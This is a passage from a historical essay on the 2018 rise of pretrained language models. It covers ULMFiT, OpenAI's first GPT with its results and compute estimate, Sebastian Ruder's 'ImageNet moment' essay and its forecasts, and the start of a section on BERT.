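Read literally, the comment fits the 2018 paper well. "Generally capable NLP models" are models that can handle many language tasks, and a method for "any NLP task" is a way of making them, which is the reuse claim again. Howard went further about five years after the paper, in the Latent Space podcast interview *The End of Finetuning*. He traced the idea to the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. He had wondered for decades whether a neural network could take in enough text to do the same. He reasoned that a model would have to know that the world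 contains objects, people and causes to finish sentences in Wikipedia accurately, and that fine-tuning could then draw on these "latent capabilities". Friends in NLP told him that it definitely wouldn't work.

None of this is in the 2018 paper, which mentions sentiment and sentence structure but not knowledge of the world. The omission is only weak evidence of what Howard expected, because Ruder wrote the paper. Howard says Ruder approached him after seeing the fast.ai course and offered to turn the method into a paper that could count towards Ruder's doctorate.

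There are also reasons to treat Howard's later account cautiously. He gave it after ChatGPT had made the idea look prescient, and he has a stake in it. His speaker biography for a Linux Foundation event places ULMFiT "at the heart of all of today's major language models". He told Latent Space that he had trained on the whole of Wikipedia, but ULMFiT's 28,595 training articles were less than 1% of the English edition. He also recalled Alec Radford, the lead developer of GPT, saying that he had been "pretty sure" general pretraining wouldn't work until he read the ULMFiT paper. That is hard to reconcile with Radford's own 2017 paper, which had proposed training a larger model on a wider mix of text, although Radford did name ULMFiT as an inspiration when he announced GPT.

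Even if the account is accurate, Howard was not predicting that more computing power would bring general ability. He told Latent Space that he had always researched how to get better results with less data and computing power, and that he disliked building things that most people did not have the computers to use. In the Hacker News thread he still maintained that zero-shot use, in which a model performs a task without labelled examples of it, "was actually not the correct path".

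## OpenAI's first GPT: the same method with a call for more computing power

In June 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues published *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a transformer to predict the next word in several thousand books, then fine-tuned it on a dozen language tasks. In an accompanying blog post dated 11 June, *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning*, OpenAI called the method a combination of two existing ideas, transformers and pretraining on unlabelled text. The name GPT does not appear in the paper, and Ruder called the model "the OpenAI transformer".

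OpenAI's first GPT used broadly the same method as Howard and Ruder. OpenAI replaced their LSTM with a larger transformer and applied the method to inference, question answering and sentence similarity as well as classification. OpenAI ended its post by arguing for using more computing power.

### A transformer trained on books

The network has 12 stacked transformer blocks and represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as 768 numbers. It handles up to 512 tokens at once. During pretraining, a mask hides the later tokens so that the network can't copy the one it has to predict. The training objective is the forward half of ELMo's.

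Radford and colleagues trained GPT on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. They chose it for its long continuous passages. ELMo's corpus was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled, so a network could not learn from it how one sentence leads to the next. After 100 passes through the books, GPT reached a perplexity of 18.4 per token. This cannot be compared with ELMo's 39.7, because the texts differ and GPT predicted pieces of words, which are easier to predict than whole words.

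Radford and colleagues concluded that text with long-range structure suits this kind of pretraining, but they did not test this by pretraining the same transformer on shuffled sentences. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that it was an open question how much of the benefit came from handling longer contexts and how much from knowledge of the world.

### Rewriting each task as one sequence

Radford and colleagues used the same transformer for every task and changed the form of the input, rather than building a network for each task. OpenAI's post illustrates this with a pair of sentences from SNLI. The first is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people," the second is "A man is driving down a lonely road," and the correct label is "contradicts".

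The team joined the two sentences into a single sequence, with a start marker before the first, a delimiter between them and an end marker after the second. The transformer then processed the sequence from left to right, as it had processed the books. Each token's vector can draw on every earlier token, so the vector for "lonely" can reflect "crowd" in the first sentence. The end marker comes after both sentences, so its final vector is a natural summary of the pair.

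A new output layer multiplies that vector by one set of 768 weights for each label to produce three scores. For example, the scores might be 0.5 for "follows", 1.0 for "neutral" and 2.5 for "contradicts". Taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities of about 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the system answers "contradicts". Fine-tuning adjusts the whole transformer and the new layer to raise the probability of the correct label. Only the output weights and the marker vectors start from random values.

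In similarity tasks, the two sentences have no natural order, so the team ran both orders through the network and added the two final vectors. For multiple-choice questions, they built one sequence per answer, containing the passage, the question, a delimiter and that answer, and turned the scores into probabilities across the answers.

During fine-tuning the network also kept practising next-word prediction on the task's own text. The combined objective was

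L = L(task) + 0.5 · L(next word)

Three passes through the labelled examples were enough for most tasks. The team did not use ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing, but OpenAI suggested in the post that more elaborate techniques like it would probably bring substantial gains.

### Gains and losses on thirteen datasets

Most of the scores below are accuracies. QQP and MRPC use F1, and STS-B and CoLA use correlations multiplied by 100.

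| Dataset | Task | Best earlier result | GPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | inference from photo captions | 89.3 | 89.9 | +0.6 |
| MultiNLI, matched | inference, familiar genres | 80.6 | 82.1 | +1.5 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | inference, new genres | 80.1 | 81.4 | +1.3 |
| SciTail | inference from science-exam material | 83.3 | 88.3 | +5.0 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 82.3 | 88.1 | +5.8 |
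| RTE | inference, small dataset | 61.7 | 56.0 | −5.7 |
| STS-B | sentence similarity | 81.0 | 82.0 | +1.0 |
| QQP | duplicate questions | 66.1 | 70.3 | +4.2 |
| MRPC | news paraphrases | 86.0 | 82.3 | −3.7 |
| RACE | school reading exams | 53.3 | 59.0 | +5.7 |
| ROCStories | choosing the right ending to a story | 77.6 | 86.5 | +8.9 |
| COPA | choosing a cause or an effect | 71.2 | 78.6 | +7.4 |
| SST-2 | film-review sentiment | 93.2 | 91.3 | −1.9 |
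| CoLA | grammatical acceptability | 35.0 | 45.4 | +10.4 |

GPT set records on nine of 12 datasets by the paper's count, which omits COPA and counts MultiNLI once. It averaged 72.8 on GLUE, against 68.9 for the best earlier system. Radford and colleagues give this improvement as 5.5 points in their introduction, but the scores in their table differ by 3.9.

Some of GPT's gains are more impressive than others because the earlier results varied in strength. On SNLI, MultiNLI and RACE, the previous best results came from ensembles of three to nine models, and GPT beat them as a single model. Its margin over the best earlier single system on MultiNLI was about 3.5 points. The previous best results on CoLA, QQP and QNLI were baselines from the GLUE paper, which had come out only two months before. Few teams had yet tried to beat them, so the 10.4-point gain on CoLA overstates the advance.

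OpenAI was most excited about its results on RACE, ROCStories and COPA. In one RACE passage, a girl hands a letter back to the postman without paying for it. The correct answer is that she already knows what the letter would have told her, because her fiancé has marked the envelope with signs. A reader has to connect several sentences to work this out. In a COPA item, a man breaks his toe and the system must decide whether the cause was a hole in his sock or a hammer he dropped on his foot.

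On ROCStories, GPT's error rate fell from 22.4% to 13.5%, a cut of about 40%. Its RACE score was still only 59.0%, on questions with four possible answers. The gain on RACE came mainly from the high-school exams, where accuracy rose from 50.3% to 57.4%, while accuracy on the middle-school exams rose from 60.2% to 62.9%. OpenAI noted that these datasets "are thought to require" reasoning over several sentences and knowledge of the world, and took the results as a sign that GPT had acquired these skills mostly from unlabelled text. That inference depends on the datasets measuring what their designers intended, which researchers had just begun to doubt about SNLI.

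GPT lost to other systems on three datasets: RTE, MRPC and SST-2. RTE is one of the smallest datasets, and GPT's 56.0% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no task. The better system had learned several tasks together, and Radford and colleagues thought GPT would probably benefit from doing the same, but had not tried it. On MRPC, another small dataset, GPT lost to a method from 2013. On SST-2, the record belonged to a 2017 LSTM that Radford had also worked on. Pretraining was supposed to help most on small datasets, but the results on RTE and MRPC showed that it did not guarantee a good score on them.

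### Which parts of the method mattered

Radford and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and measured the effect on eight of the GLUE tasks. The table gives the average over all eight and the scores on four of them.

| Version | Average | MultiNLI | STS-B | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.7 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 56.0 |
| No pretraining | 59.9 | 75.7 | 30.9 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
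| LSTM in place of the transformer | 69.1 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 83.2 | 54.6 |
| No next-word practice during fine-tuning | 75.0 | 81.1 | 83.2 | 84.9 | 54.4 |

Pretraining raised the score on every task, by about 51 points on STS-B but only 2 on RTE. It also mattered more than the choice of network, since a pretrained LSTM scored 9.2 points higher on average than a transformer without pretraining. The comparison between the two pretrained networks is rougher, because the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had 12 blocks. Continuing to train on next-word prediction during fine-tuning slightly lowered the average score. It helped on the inference tasks and QQP but hurt on the other four, including MRPC, where leaving it out would have closed more than half of the gap to the record.

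In another experiment, the team copied only some of the pretrained layers before fine-tuning on MultiNLI, an inference test, and RACE, a set of reading exams. Copying the word vectors alone improved the scores, and each additional block improved them further, including the last blocks, which are the closest to next-word prediction. The total gain on MultiNLI reached 9%. (The table above implies a gain of 6.1 points, and Radford and colleagues do not explain the difference.) This is strong evidence that word vectors alone had left most of the available benefit unused.

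### Tasks without any labelled training

Radford and colleagues wanted to know why predicting words helped with other tasks. They suggested that the network learns to do some of those tasks because doing so improves its predictions. To test this, they devised ways to get answers from the pretrained model zero-shot, meaning before any fine-tuning.

To test sentiment, OpenAI added the word "very" to the end of each film-review sentence and compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.002 and "negative" 0.0005 (invented figures) after a sentence praising the acting, the prediction is "positive", even though the model may give many other words higher probabilities. OpenAI reported an accuracy of about 80%, similar to classic baselines. The same kind of transformer reached 84.0% when trained only on the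 labelled sentences, without pretraining. Pretraining on books had therefore taught the model nearly as much about sentiment as the labels taught a new network.

The other three methods also relied on the probabilities the model gave to text:

- For grammatical acceptability, they averaged the log-probability of a sentence's tokens, as in the calculation of perplexity, and called the sentence acceptable if the average was above a threshold.
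- For RACE, they gave the model the passage and the question, then chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability.
- For pronouns, they replaced the pronoun with each of the two things it might refer to and checked which version made the rest of the sentence more probable. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the method compares how probable "is too big" is after "the trophy" and after "the suitcase".

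The team tracked these scores throughout pretraining, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best single model at the time:

(score − guessing) / (best − guessing)

On this scale, 80% accuracy on film-review sentiment is about 0.7, since guessing gives 50% and the record was 93.2%. The scores rose steadily as pretraining continued, while a network with random parameters did no better than chance. An LSTM's scores were more erratic, which the team took as a sign that the transformer's design helps with transfer.

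The absolute results were often poor. On question answering, the zero-shot method did worse than a sliding-window baseline, a simple program that picks the answer whose words best match some stretch of the passage. The methods also relied on a person to come up with the word "very", limit the choice to two words and set a threshold for acceptability. The experiments do support the team's explanation for transfer, because the model improved at several tasks together without being trained on them. They are weaker evidence about scale, because the curves show one network improving with more training on the same books, and Radford and colleagues report no results for a larger or smaller transformer.

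### The computing estimate

An appendix to the post contains a calculation that the paper lacks. OpenAI multiplied the number of graphics processors by the days of training, each processor's peak speed and the share of that speed it had actually used:

8 processors × 30 days × 12 teraflop/s × 0.33 ≈ 0.96 petaflop/s-days

A teraflop/s is 10¹² operations a second, and a petaflop/s-day is the computing done in one day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The exact product is 0.95, so OpenAI probably used one-third for the last factor. The total of about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations is rough because it depends on an estimate of how busy the processors were, and it covers only the final training run. OpenAI gave the calculation because it was "increasingly interested" in how the computing used in training relates to the results. A month earlier, it had published an analysis of the growth in AI training runs.

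### What the paper and the post claimed

Both documents claim that the pretrained model can be reused across tasks. In the paper, Radford and colleagues describe their goal as "a universal representation that transfers with little adaptation to a wide range of tasks", and they largely achieve it for English language tasks. They conclude that the model "acquires significant world knowledge", a bolder claim than any in the ELMo or ULMFiT papers, although they had not separated such knowledge from the other things the model learned. They end by hoping that the work will encourage research on learning from unlabelled data, in language and in other fields.

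OpenAI makes the case for scaling up only in its post. Under the heading "Scaling the approach", it reported that a better language model tended to do better on later tasks. It had used a single machine with eight processors and about 5GB of text, and it concluded that there was "significant room for improvement using the well-validated approach of more compute and data". In the post's opening summary, OpenAI also said it hoped others would try the idea on larger and more varied datasets. OpenAI trained its next model, GPT-2, on 40GB of text, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

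The evidence for this forecast was limited. Apart from the zero-shot curves, OpenAI gave no figures linking language modelling to later tasks, and the ELMo team had found a case where a much lower perplexity barely changed sentiment accuracy. "Well-validated" can only refer to experience elsewhere in machine learning, since OpenAI had trained one transformer of one size. The forecast was a reasonable bet, and more definite than any the ELMo or ULMFiT developers had made.

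The post also lists three drawbacks. The first was the amount of computing required, since pretraining took a month on eight processors while many earlier systems trained on one. OpenAI called this step "expensive", but a few paragraphs later, when arguing for scaling, it called the same machine "commodity hardware". The second was that text gives an incomplete and sometimes inaccurate picture of the world, and models pick up the biases in it. The last was "still brittle generalization", meaning that language models of the time still behaved in "surprising and counterintuitive" ways on unfamiliar or deliberately difficult inputs. OpenAI saw some progress on this point. On a test of whether inference systems know how everyday words relate to one another, GPT scored 83.75%, about the same as a system that had help from WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings.

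Neither document contains the general-capability claim. OpenAI went no further than writing that "there's hope for developing complex language understanding capabilities via unsupervised techniques". It called the system "task-agnostic", which in context means that one network can handle many language tasks. A reader in June 2018 would have found a forecast of better scores on language tests and no suggestion of human-level AI, whatever OpenAI's staff expected in private.

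### Reception before BERT

Researchers and engineers mostly saw GPT as another success for transfer learning. Later in June, Ruder (2018) recommended the paper in an issue of his email newsletter, *Transfer learning, Chris Olah, Software 2.0, NMT with attention notebook*, and placed it "in the same line" as ELMo and ULMFiT. He credited it with a more expressive network and simple input formats, and called the zero-shot results "a cool aspect". He did not mention OpenAI's call for more computing power. In his July essay in The Gradient, he gave the zero-shot results half a sentence, as an example of how few labelled examples the new models needed. Ruder was not neutral, since he had helped create ULMFiT, but he was well placed to know what his colleagues were discussing. By the time of the newsletter, Hugging Face had already converted OpenAI's code to PyTorch, a popular programming framework,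 which shows that people wanted to use the model.

Practitioners outside the research community saw GPT as a way to avoid heavy computing, while OpenAI saw the same result as a reason to do more of it. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, a group that advised companies on machine learning, cited the OpenAI and ULMFiT papers in its August 2018 newsletter, *Breakthroughs in transfer learning for natural language processing*, as evidence that next-word prediction could do for language what ImageNet had done for vision. The group wrote that NLP seemed to be "on the cusp of a revolution", meaning that ordinary companies could make better use of their own text. It liked that one organization could train a large model and everybody else could then use it for free.

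The press paid more attention to ELMo. A Wired article from September, which the blogger prabhul (2018) reposted and ArtsJournal excerpted, is mostly about ELMo and mentions OpenAI once, beside fast.ai and the Allen Institute. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had added ELMo to a program that maps the grammatical structure of sentences, making it the most accurate in the world. He told Wired that it was unclear how far such results could go, whether with more data or with added constraints on how the networks learn. The article ends by suggesting that AI as fluent as a person "may require a new approach entirely".

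BERT appeared in October with higher scores and got most of the attention. In an oral history of the period, Quanta Magazine (2025) credited BERT with breaking the field's records and mentioned GPT in brackets, as "a lesser-known model from OpenAI".

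## The essay that declared an "ImageNet moment"

On 8 July 2018, four weeks after OpenAI released GPT, Sebastian Ruder published "NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived" in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The title gave the year's results a name that stuck. Ruder wrote that ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT "may have the same wide-ranging impact on NLP" as pretrained ImageNet models had had on computer vision. The essay was one of two published on the opening day of the magazine's opinion section, according to the section's index, The Gradient's *Perspectives* (2018).

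### What ImageNet did for computer vision

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, according to Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, with labels that people checked by hand. Its creators published it in 2009 and soon started an annual competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with a deep neural network. Its five best guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Ruder described the result as "arguably triggering the explosion of deep learning" in machine-learning research.

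Researchers then began to reuse ImageNet networks on other sets of pictures, a practice Howard and Ruder later copied for ULMFiT. Ruder cited a 2014 study by Donahue and colleagues in which this worked well with as little as one positive example per category. Other teams used ImageNet networks to find objects in a scene, outline them, estimate people's poses and recognize actions in video. By 2018, Ruder wrote, people in the field considered it "foolhardy" not to start from an ImageNet network.

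"ImageNet moment" can refer to the 2012 victory, which persuaded many researchers that deep learning worked, or to the slower change in habits that followed, when engineers stopped training vision networks from scratch. Ruder mentioned both but based his argument on the second, and he ended by predicting what would be "in the toolbox of every NLP practitioner". A reader who knew ImageNet only for the 2012 victory could easily have taken the title as a larger claim.

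### The argument for language modelling

Ruder began with the limits of word vectors. He compared a language system that starts from them to a vision system that starts with only edge detectors. In his view, a fully pretrained network also supplies the equivalent of detectors for shapes and whole objects.

He then asked what makes a dataset good for pretraining. Vision researchers had only partial answers. Cutting the number of ImageNet categories, or the number of pictures in each, reduced performance surprisingly little, and more data did not always help. Ruder concluded that the dataset should have millions of examples and represent the range of problems in the field. He considered five candidates for language.

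| Candidate task | Data Ruder mentioned | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | over 100,000 questions (SQuAD) | paid workers |
| Natural language inference | 570,000 sentence pairs (SNLI) | paid workers |
| Translation | 40 million English–French sentence pairs | human translators |
| Parsing (mapping sentence structure) | millions of rough parses | existing parsing programs |
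| Language modelling | benchmarks of up to 1 billion words | the text itself |

SQuAD and SNLI do not meet his first requirement, but he accepted them because the tasks "would allow the collection of" enough examples. He had a better reason to doubt them, since human annotators leave accidental clues, and in SNLI these are enough to predict about 67% of the labels.

On his second requirement, Ruder argued that predicting the next word accurately requires grammar, meaning and some knowledge of the world. He cited studies in which language models had learned links between distant words, nested sentence structure and sentiment. Language modelling also did better than autoencoding on grammatical tests, although Dai and Le's autoencoder had done slightly better on film reviews.

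Translation was language modeling's strongest rival as a pretraining task, because it has plenty of data and a translator must attend to the whole meaning of a sentence. Ruder did not compare the two directly, and the best evidence for language modeling was that ELMo beat CoVe on sentiment analysis. He argued against translation mostly because few of the more than 4,500 languages with over 1,000 speakers have large collections of translated sentences.

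As proof that the idea worked in practice, Ruder cited the three systems' results, which he called "overwhelming". He wrote that improvements such as ELMo's were often 10–20% over the state of the art. The ELMo paper does not support that range. Compared with the best earlier single models rather than the team's own baselines, ELMo cut errors by about 16% on semantic role labelling, 10% on coreference and 9% on SQuAD, and by less than 4% on the other three tasks. The gains were unusually broad, but smaller than the essay suggested.

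### The missing theory

Ruder admitted that nobody understood well why ImageNet networks transfer, or why language models do. He suggested a framework that Jonathan Baxter had published in 2000, called bias learning. "Bias" here means a restriction on the solutions a learner will consider, and a good restriction lets it learn a new task from few examples. In simplified form, the learner looks for the set of solutions H with the lowest value of

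E(H) = average over tasks T of [ min over h in H of error(h, T) ]

Here h is one solution from the set H, error(h, T) is its error rate on task T, and the average covers every task in the field. Pretraining corresponds roughly to choosing H, and fine-tuning to choosing the best h in H for one task. Baxter showed that a set that works on enough tasks will probably work on new ones, if all the tasks come from the same source.

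Ruder treated ImageNet training as a large number of yes-or-no tasks, one per category ("is this a beagle?"), and next-word prediction as a similar collection with one task per word in the vocabulary. Since vocabularies run to tens of thousands of words, a language model is trained on a great many tasks. The argument is weakest in requiring that new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks. "Is the next word 'delicious'?" and "does this sentence contradict that one?" do not obviously share a source, and a theory would have to explain whether training on the first kind of task helps with the second. Ruder claimed only that the resulting representations were "likely helpful", and he called for much more research.

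### Where the comparison holds

The ImageNet comparison describes well how engineers would work, and ELMo's two layers even specialized a little, as the layers of a vision network do.

The details of the method carried over less well from vision to language. Retraining only the last layer, a common choice in vision, worked poorly for ULMFiT. Copying GPT's last blocks helped, although the last layers of a vision network are the most specialized.

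The largest difference is in the data. People had to collect ImageNet's pictures and check their labels, so the dataset had a fixed size and enlarging it cost money. A language model's training text needs no labels, and anyone can add more of it. According to the software developer Simon Willison, BERT was trained on 3.3 billion tokens and a successor, ModernBERT, on 2 trillion. That is about 600 times as much data, though the networks are similar in size. Willison gives 110 and 340 million parameters for the two BERT models, and 140 and 395 million for the two ModernBERT models.

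Vision researchers were also starting to move away from hand labels. Ruder mentioned that a team at Facebook had pretrained a network to predict the hashtags on billions of photographs and had then reached record accuracy on ImageNet. According to slides by van der Maaten (2020), the researchers chose a set of hashtags, merged those with the same meaning, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and downloaded every public Instagram picture that had at least one of them. This gave them 17,517 hashtags and about 3.5 billion images, roughly 250 times the size of ImageNet. The hashtags were free, and the method worked even though they were often wrong.

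Ruder noted that text was "potentially unlimited", but he presented this as a way to build systems for languages with few labelled datasets. He did not suggest training much larger networks on much more text, which OpenAI had proposed in June. The ImageNet analogy may have made the idea of scaling up easier to miss, because ImageNet was a fixed resource that people trained on once and then reused.

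### What readers took from the phrase

By 2018, ImageNet networks had become standard tools, but none had become a general system. A network pretrained on ImageNet might be used in a camera, a car or a photo-tagging service, and each use needed further training. A reader who took the comparison seriously would have expected the same in NLP, with cheaper products, fewer labelled examples and a standard file to download at the start of a project. Of the three claims, the phrase conveyed the reuse claim very well. It supported the scale claim only weakly, since Ruder himself reported that more ImageNet data had not always helped, and it had nothing to do with human-level ability.

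Most people who repeated the phrase understood it this way. In late August Cloudera Fast Forward Labs quoted Ruder's title and predicted that transfer learning would lower "the barrier to entry" in NLP as it had in vision. The consultants compared it to how someone who can throw a baseball doesn't have to relearn throwing to throw a football. *Ten trends in deep learning NLP*, a post on FloydHub's company blog, took the phrase to mean that the field was getting closer to having "core building blocks" that others could use.

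The phrase reached the general public through Wired's *AI Can Recognize Images. But Can It Understand This Headline?* (2018), which other sites were carrying by 7 September. The article opens with the 2012 result, self-driving cars and Facebook's photo tagging, then introduces the language models and quotes Ruder's name for them. It therefore presents both meanings of "ImageNet moment" together, the sudden breakthrough and the reusable tool. The expectations it reports are modest, however. Ruder hoped the new models would become a simple replacement for word embeddings, and Matthew Peters, who led the ELMo team, said that researchers would never have enough labelled data and needed to learn from messy, unlabelled text.

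Some later retellings credited Ruder with predicting that advances in language would transform AI as a whole, but the essay contains no such prediction. His *A Review of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing* lists pretrained language models as the last of eight milestones, after others such as word embeddings and attention. That places them among the field's major advances, but as the next step in a sequence.

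The doubts published in 2018 were mostly about the scores and rarely about the ImageNet comparison itself. Peters told Wired that other researchers would have to test how robust ELMo was and what "hidden surprises" it might contain, and the article warned that such models could absorb stereotypes from their text, such as doctors being men and nurses women. *NLP's generalization problem, and how researchers are tackling it*, also published in The Gradient, came closest to a rebuttal. It describes the best systems as "both brittle and spurious" and rejects the idea that matching people on a reading test shows true understanding. Ruder would have agreed with much of this, since he had cited similar evidence against SNLI. The objection weakens his "overwhelming" proof more than his forecast about tools, because engineers may well adopt a model that understands little if it makes fewer errors.

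### How the essay's predictions turned out

Ruder's one dated forecast was that practitioners would "very likely" download pretrained language models instead of word embeddings within a year, by July 2019. Among researchers he was right. His *10 ML & NLP Research Highlights of 2019* described pretraining on unlabelled text as "prevalent in NLP this year", mainly because of BERT. Ruder was judging his own forecast, but Towards Data Science's *2019*, a review of the year's work on BERT, describes the same "major shift" to transferring entire models. *NLP in Industry, Leaderboard madness, fast.ai NLP, Transfer learning tools*, a 2019 issue of Ruder's newsletter, listed a German version of BERT, three multilingual sentence encoders from Google and a software library for reusing such models, all available to download. A textbook from the technical publisher Manning later described the new models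 as changing how people built NLP systems "within months".

It is less clear how far the change had reached ordinary practitioners. In October 2019 Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, surveyed nearly 20,000 data professionals. According to Business Over Broadway's *Top Machine Learning Algorithms, Frameworks, Tools and Products Used by Data Scientists*, 6% of them regularly used transformers, against 23% for recurrent networks and 69% for linear or logistic regression. Kaggle's *State of Data Science and Machine Learning 2019* (2019), which covers only the respondents employed as data scientists, also found that simple methods were the most widely used. These figures show that in late 2019 the change was still confined to a small part of data science, but they do not refute Ruder, because many of the respondents never worked with text, and anyone using ELMo or ULMFiT would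 have counted as a user of recurrent networks.

The forecast was also right about how people would use the models. In October 2025 empiko, a Hacker News commenter who had worked in the field since 2014, recalled that most people had used BERT and similar models to build custom classifiers. Even in 2018 and 2019, empiko wrote, solving a task by asking a model a question in plain language "was considered completely impossible".

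Ruder's second testable claim was that one "monolithic" model is "ill-equipped" to capture the information some tasks need. His example was following the characters in a story, which requires working out who "she" or "the captain" is. The evidence was already mixed when he wrote. GPT had just set a record for choosing the right ending to a story, but OpenAI had fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for that task.

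By 2025 Ruder's statement was wrong for most of the tasks he had in mind. In the same October 2025 thread, Al-Khwarizmi listed what a single large language model could do, including answering questions, translating and creative writing, and called these abilities "a totally unexpected development". According to empiko, many of the field's older techniques had gone out of date after GPT-3 and ChatGPT. These are two forum comments, not measurements, but they describe everyday use that is easy to confirm. In 2026 anyone can paste a short story into a general chat model and ask what happened to a character, and the model has no separate component for resolving pronouns. The statement may still hold for some narrow technical tasks, such as tagging parts of speech or parsing, where some researchers still find general models weaker than they would like. Ruder said only "certain" tasks, so he was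 not wholly wrong, but his own example turned out to be wrong.

His third statement was that most common sense is difficult to learn from text alone and requires outside information. This fits poorly with his argument a few paragraphs earlier that the most accurate language models must acquire something like common sense to predict words. The study he cited, by Lucy and Gauthier, had tested word vectors, which he was telling readers to leave behind, so it was poor evidence about what a whole pretrained network could learn.

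Ruder's statement held up for a while. In January 2020, eighteen months after the essay, MIT Technology Review's *AI still doesn't have the common sense to understand human language* (2020) reported new work from the Allen Institute for AI. The headline was consistent with Ruder's statement, and according to the subheading, AI understood "less than we thought" of what it read.

By 2025 and 2026, most common sense had proved much easier for language models to acquire than Ruder expected. Al-Khwarizmi noted that they had begun to state real facts, "in spite of the occasional hallucinations", without anyone having designed them to. Facts are not quite the same as common sense, but current chat models also routinely answer the kind of everyday question that researchers once used to show that models lacked it, such as why a large trophy won't go into a small suitcase. It is harder to judge what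 models can learn "from text alone", because developers now train their leading models on images and people's ratings of answers as well as text. Ruder's stronger claim, that outside information is required, therefore remains undecided. But most builders of these systems have been able to ignore the practical advice that followed from it, which was to add a separate source of common-sense knowledge.

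## BERT: record scores and a finding about model size

Google researchers posted BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) in October 2018, four months after OpenAI released GPT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) followed OpenAI's general method, pretraining a transformer on raw text and then fine-tuning all of it on each task. Their main change was to pretrain the model to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next word.

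### Filling in blanks

A network with several layers can't simply use the words on both sides to predict a word, because the word itself leaks in through its neighbors. In "my dog is hairy", for example, the first layer would mix "hairy" into the vector for "dog", and the second layer could read the answer from there. GPT's developers prevented this by hiding all later words, and ELMo's by training a separate model for each direction. Devlin and colleagues instead hid the word to be predicted, which let BERT use the words on both sides.

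For each stretch of text, their program picks 15% of the tokens at random as the ones to predict. If it picks "hairy", it does one of three things:

- 80% of the time it replaces the word with a blank symbol ("my dog is ___").
- 10% of the time it puts in a random word ("my dog is apple").
- 10% of the time it leaves the word alone ("my dog is hairy").

In all three cases the network has to assign a high probability to "hairy" at that position, out of a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces. If M is the set of chosen positions, training minimizes

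L(blanks) = −(1/|M|) · Σ log p(tₖ | altered text), summed over the positions k in M

A probability of 0.05 for "hairy" adds about 3.0 to the sum, and a probability of 0.5 adds only 0.7 (invented figures).

The random and unchanged words are there because the blank symbol never occurs in a real task. Since any visible word may be wrong or need predicting, the network has to compute a useful vector for every word. After fine-tuning, the mixture made almost no difference on MultiNLI, where accuracy was 84.2% with it and 84.3% with blanks alone. It helped more when the team froze BERT and used it as a source of vectors, as ELMo's users did. On named entity recognition, F1 was then 94.9 with the mixture and 94.0 with blanks alone.

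BERT's developers also trained it on next-sentence prediction, in which the network receives two passages and decides whether the second followed the first in the original text. After "the man went to the store", the true continuation might be "he bought a gallon of milk" and the random one "penguins are flightless birds". Half the pairs were true continuations, and BERT learned to classify 97–98% of pairs correctly. The team added this task because inference and question answering depend on how two texts relate. Leaving it out lowered the score by 3.5 points on QNLI but by at most 0.6 on four other tasks. RoBERTa, a 2019 retraining of BERT, dropped the task without loss. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was 84.0% with the task and 84.7% without it, according to results reproduced in a Stanford CS224U course handout.

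### One added layer

To fine-tune BERT for MultiNLI, Devlin and colleagues joined the two sentences with a separator, much as OpenAI had done, and put a marker at the front. Each token in BERT can use text on both sides of it, so the marker's vector can summarize everything that follows. One new layer turns that vector into scores for the three labels. In the larger model the vector has 1,024 numbers, so the layer adds 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 weights to the 340 million pretrained parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them, usually in three or four passes through the labelled examples.

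SQuAD requires a stretch of text rather than a label. Here the team added two vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for the end. If T(i) is BERT's final vector for word i of the paragraph, the probability that the answer starts there is

P(start = i) = exp(S · T(i)) / Σⱼ exp(S · T(j))

The same formula with E gives the probabilities for the end of the answer. For the question of where water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation, a well-trained system gives the highest start probability to "within" and the highest end probability to "cloud", so the answer is "within a cloud".

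### What BERT gave up

GPT generates text by repeatedly choosing a next word from its predicted probabilities and adding it to the text. BERT did not learn to predict the next word from only the words before it, because in pretraining it almost always had words on both sides of a gap. Multiplying its predictions also does not give the probability of a sentence, because each prediction already depends on later words. Jacob Devlin, who led the project, later wrote on a slide that language models run in one direction because this gives a well-formed probability distribution, and added, "We don't care about this."

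The BERT team compared the version that fills in blanks with a left-to-right model of the same size trained on the same text, both without next-sentence prediction. The left-to-right model scored 82.1 against 83.9 on MultiNLI, 77.5 against 86.5 on MRPC and 77.8 against 87.9 on SQuAD. Part of the SQuAD gap came from the left-to-right model's inability to see what follows a word, and adding a two-way LSTM on top raised its score to 84.9. None of these tests required writing text, so the fill-in-the-blank model's inability to do so did not lower its scores.

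The choice affected what people tried. Outside researchers turned GPT into a chatbot that led a competition organized by several laboratories, while people used BERT mostly to label, match and extract text. In November, the trade publisher Packt told readers they could train a question-answering system with BERT in 30 minutes on one of Google's cloud processors. To generate extra questions for SQuAD training, Devlin's own group had to attach a second network to BERT. Given a sentence about a mountain in Oregon, this system wrote "What state is Roxy Ann Peak in?" The extra questions raised the score by 3.0 points. A version of BERT trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages showed that it could be reused across languages without generating text. After fine-tuning only on English inference examples, it labelled 74.3% of Spanish pairs correctly, compared with 70.7% for an earlier system that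 used machine translation, though it did worse than that system in Chinese.

### The record scores

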